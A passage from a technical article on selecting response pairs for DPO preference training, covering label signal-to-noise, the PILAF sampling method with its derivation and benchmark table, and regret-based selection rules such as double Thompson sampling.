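But the difference between A and B is only 0.2, so a hundred labels leave it unclear which is better. At the start of DPO training, the model's implicit rewards are all equal, so every label pushes the policy toward the winner and away from the loser with the same strength. Of 100 labels on A and B, about 55 push toward A and 45 toward B, for a net push of 10 with a standard deviation of 10. For A and D, the net push is 80 with a standard deviation of 6. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues more generally that large, consistent margins give DPO's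 gradient a high signal-to-noise ratio. Measuring a small difference precisely is useful to a learner that has to find the single best response, but much less useful to one that takes a limited number of training steps and could improve more by avoiding D.

The Bradley-Terry calculation also doesn't quite describe the *ActiveUltraFeedback* judge, which always picks the response with the higher score. A lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3, and DPO isn't given the size of the lead. When the scores are close, the policy may therefore learn the judge's quirks. When the team tested whole-number scores instead, the judge gave both responses the same score in 15% of pairs.

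Labels can still be useful. Pairing a large model with a tiny one teaches general competence, which most of these benchmarks measure, but it can't show whether users prefer the brief or the detailed version of a competent answer. The reward model trained on those pairs gained only 0.100, far less than with random pairs. It probably learned to recognize which of the two models wrote an answer.

### Choosing pairs by what the policy needs

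In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) ask which pairs would make a DPO step improve the KL-regularized objective fastest. The gradient of the DPO loss depends on errors in the predicted win probability, while the gradient of the objective depends on errors in the reward difference. When the errors are small, the error in win probability equals the error in reward difference multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve. DPO therefore gives little weight to errors on lopsided pairs, where the curve is nearly flat.

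PILAF corrects this by showing lopsided pairs more often. It defines two variants of the current policy $\pi$,

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^{-}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from $\pi$, and the rest have one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. With the mixing proportions in the theorem, a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $\Delta$ appears with a frequency proportional to

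$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x)\,\big(e^{\Delta} + 2 + e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

The last factor is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope, so the two cancel. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of the true objective, up to a second-order error. In the four-response example, if the policy's implicit rewards were correct, the ratio of A-D pairs to A-B pairs would be 2.8 times as high under PILAF as under ordinary sampling. PILAF therefore favors large gaps much less strongly than DeltaUCB does.

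The paper also qualifies the rule about close rewards. A label's information about the model's weights is the slope of the logistic curve times the squared difference between the two responses' gradients. If the gradients of A and D differed by twice as much as those of A and B, a label on A and D would be more informative than one on A and B (0.36 against 0.25).

The practical version uses each type of pair half the time and approximates $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ one token at a time. Generating the responses takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model was used both to compare the responses and to evaluate the results. The table gives the KL-regularized objective (higher is better) after a second round of training and after a separate run that collected new pairs at every step.

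| Source of the two responses | Second round | New pairs at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and reference policy, with XPO's loss | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the second round, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Comparing the best with the worst of eight samples helped less than PILAF did, so for a policy learning from its own responses, moderately widening the gap between the two responses seems better than making it as large as possible. However, PILAF doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, and in the first round it is identical to passive sampling because the policy is still the same as the reference policy.

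### In defense of the regret rules

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB selected good responses, as their theory predicts. Their selections averaged 4.72 and 4.77 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for random pairs and about 3.4 for the two new rules. The regret rules would therefore have given live users much better responses, but no users read the responses in an offline dataset, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* does not count this as an advantage.

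The theory also concerns a policy built from the learner's own reward estimates, whereas in *ActiveUltraFeedback* a different model learns from the pairs alone. The ensemble was built on a reward model that was already good, so it could probably rule out the weak models' answers after a few batches. Later comparisons would then rarely include those answers, and a model trained only on the pairs would get few examples of a bad answer losing. This would also explain why reward models trained on the regret rules' data did worse than those trained on random pairs. When Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learner's own ensemble to pick responses from Gemini Nano, double Thompson sampling did much better than passive sampling.

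A pool of 30 models also produces much larger gaps between responses than one model's samples do, but the tension remains when both responses come from the model being trained. In the tests of SEA, double Thompson sampling improved the final policy more slowly than two more exploratory rules. Looking for large gaps isn't a reliable remedy there, because the active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* looked for them and was often worse than random pairs.
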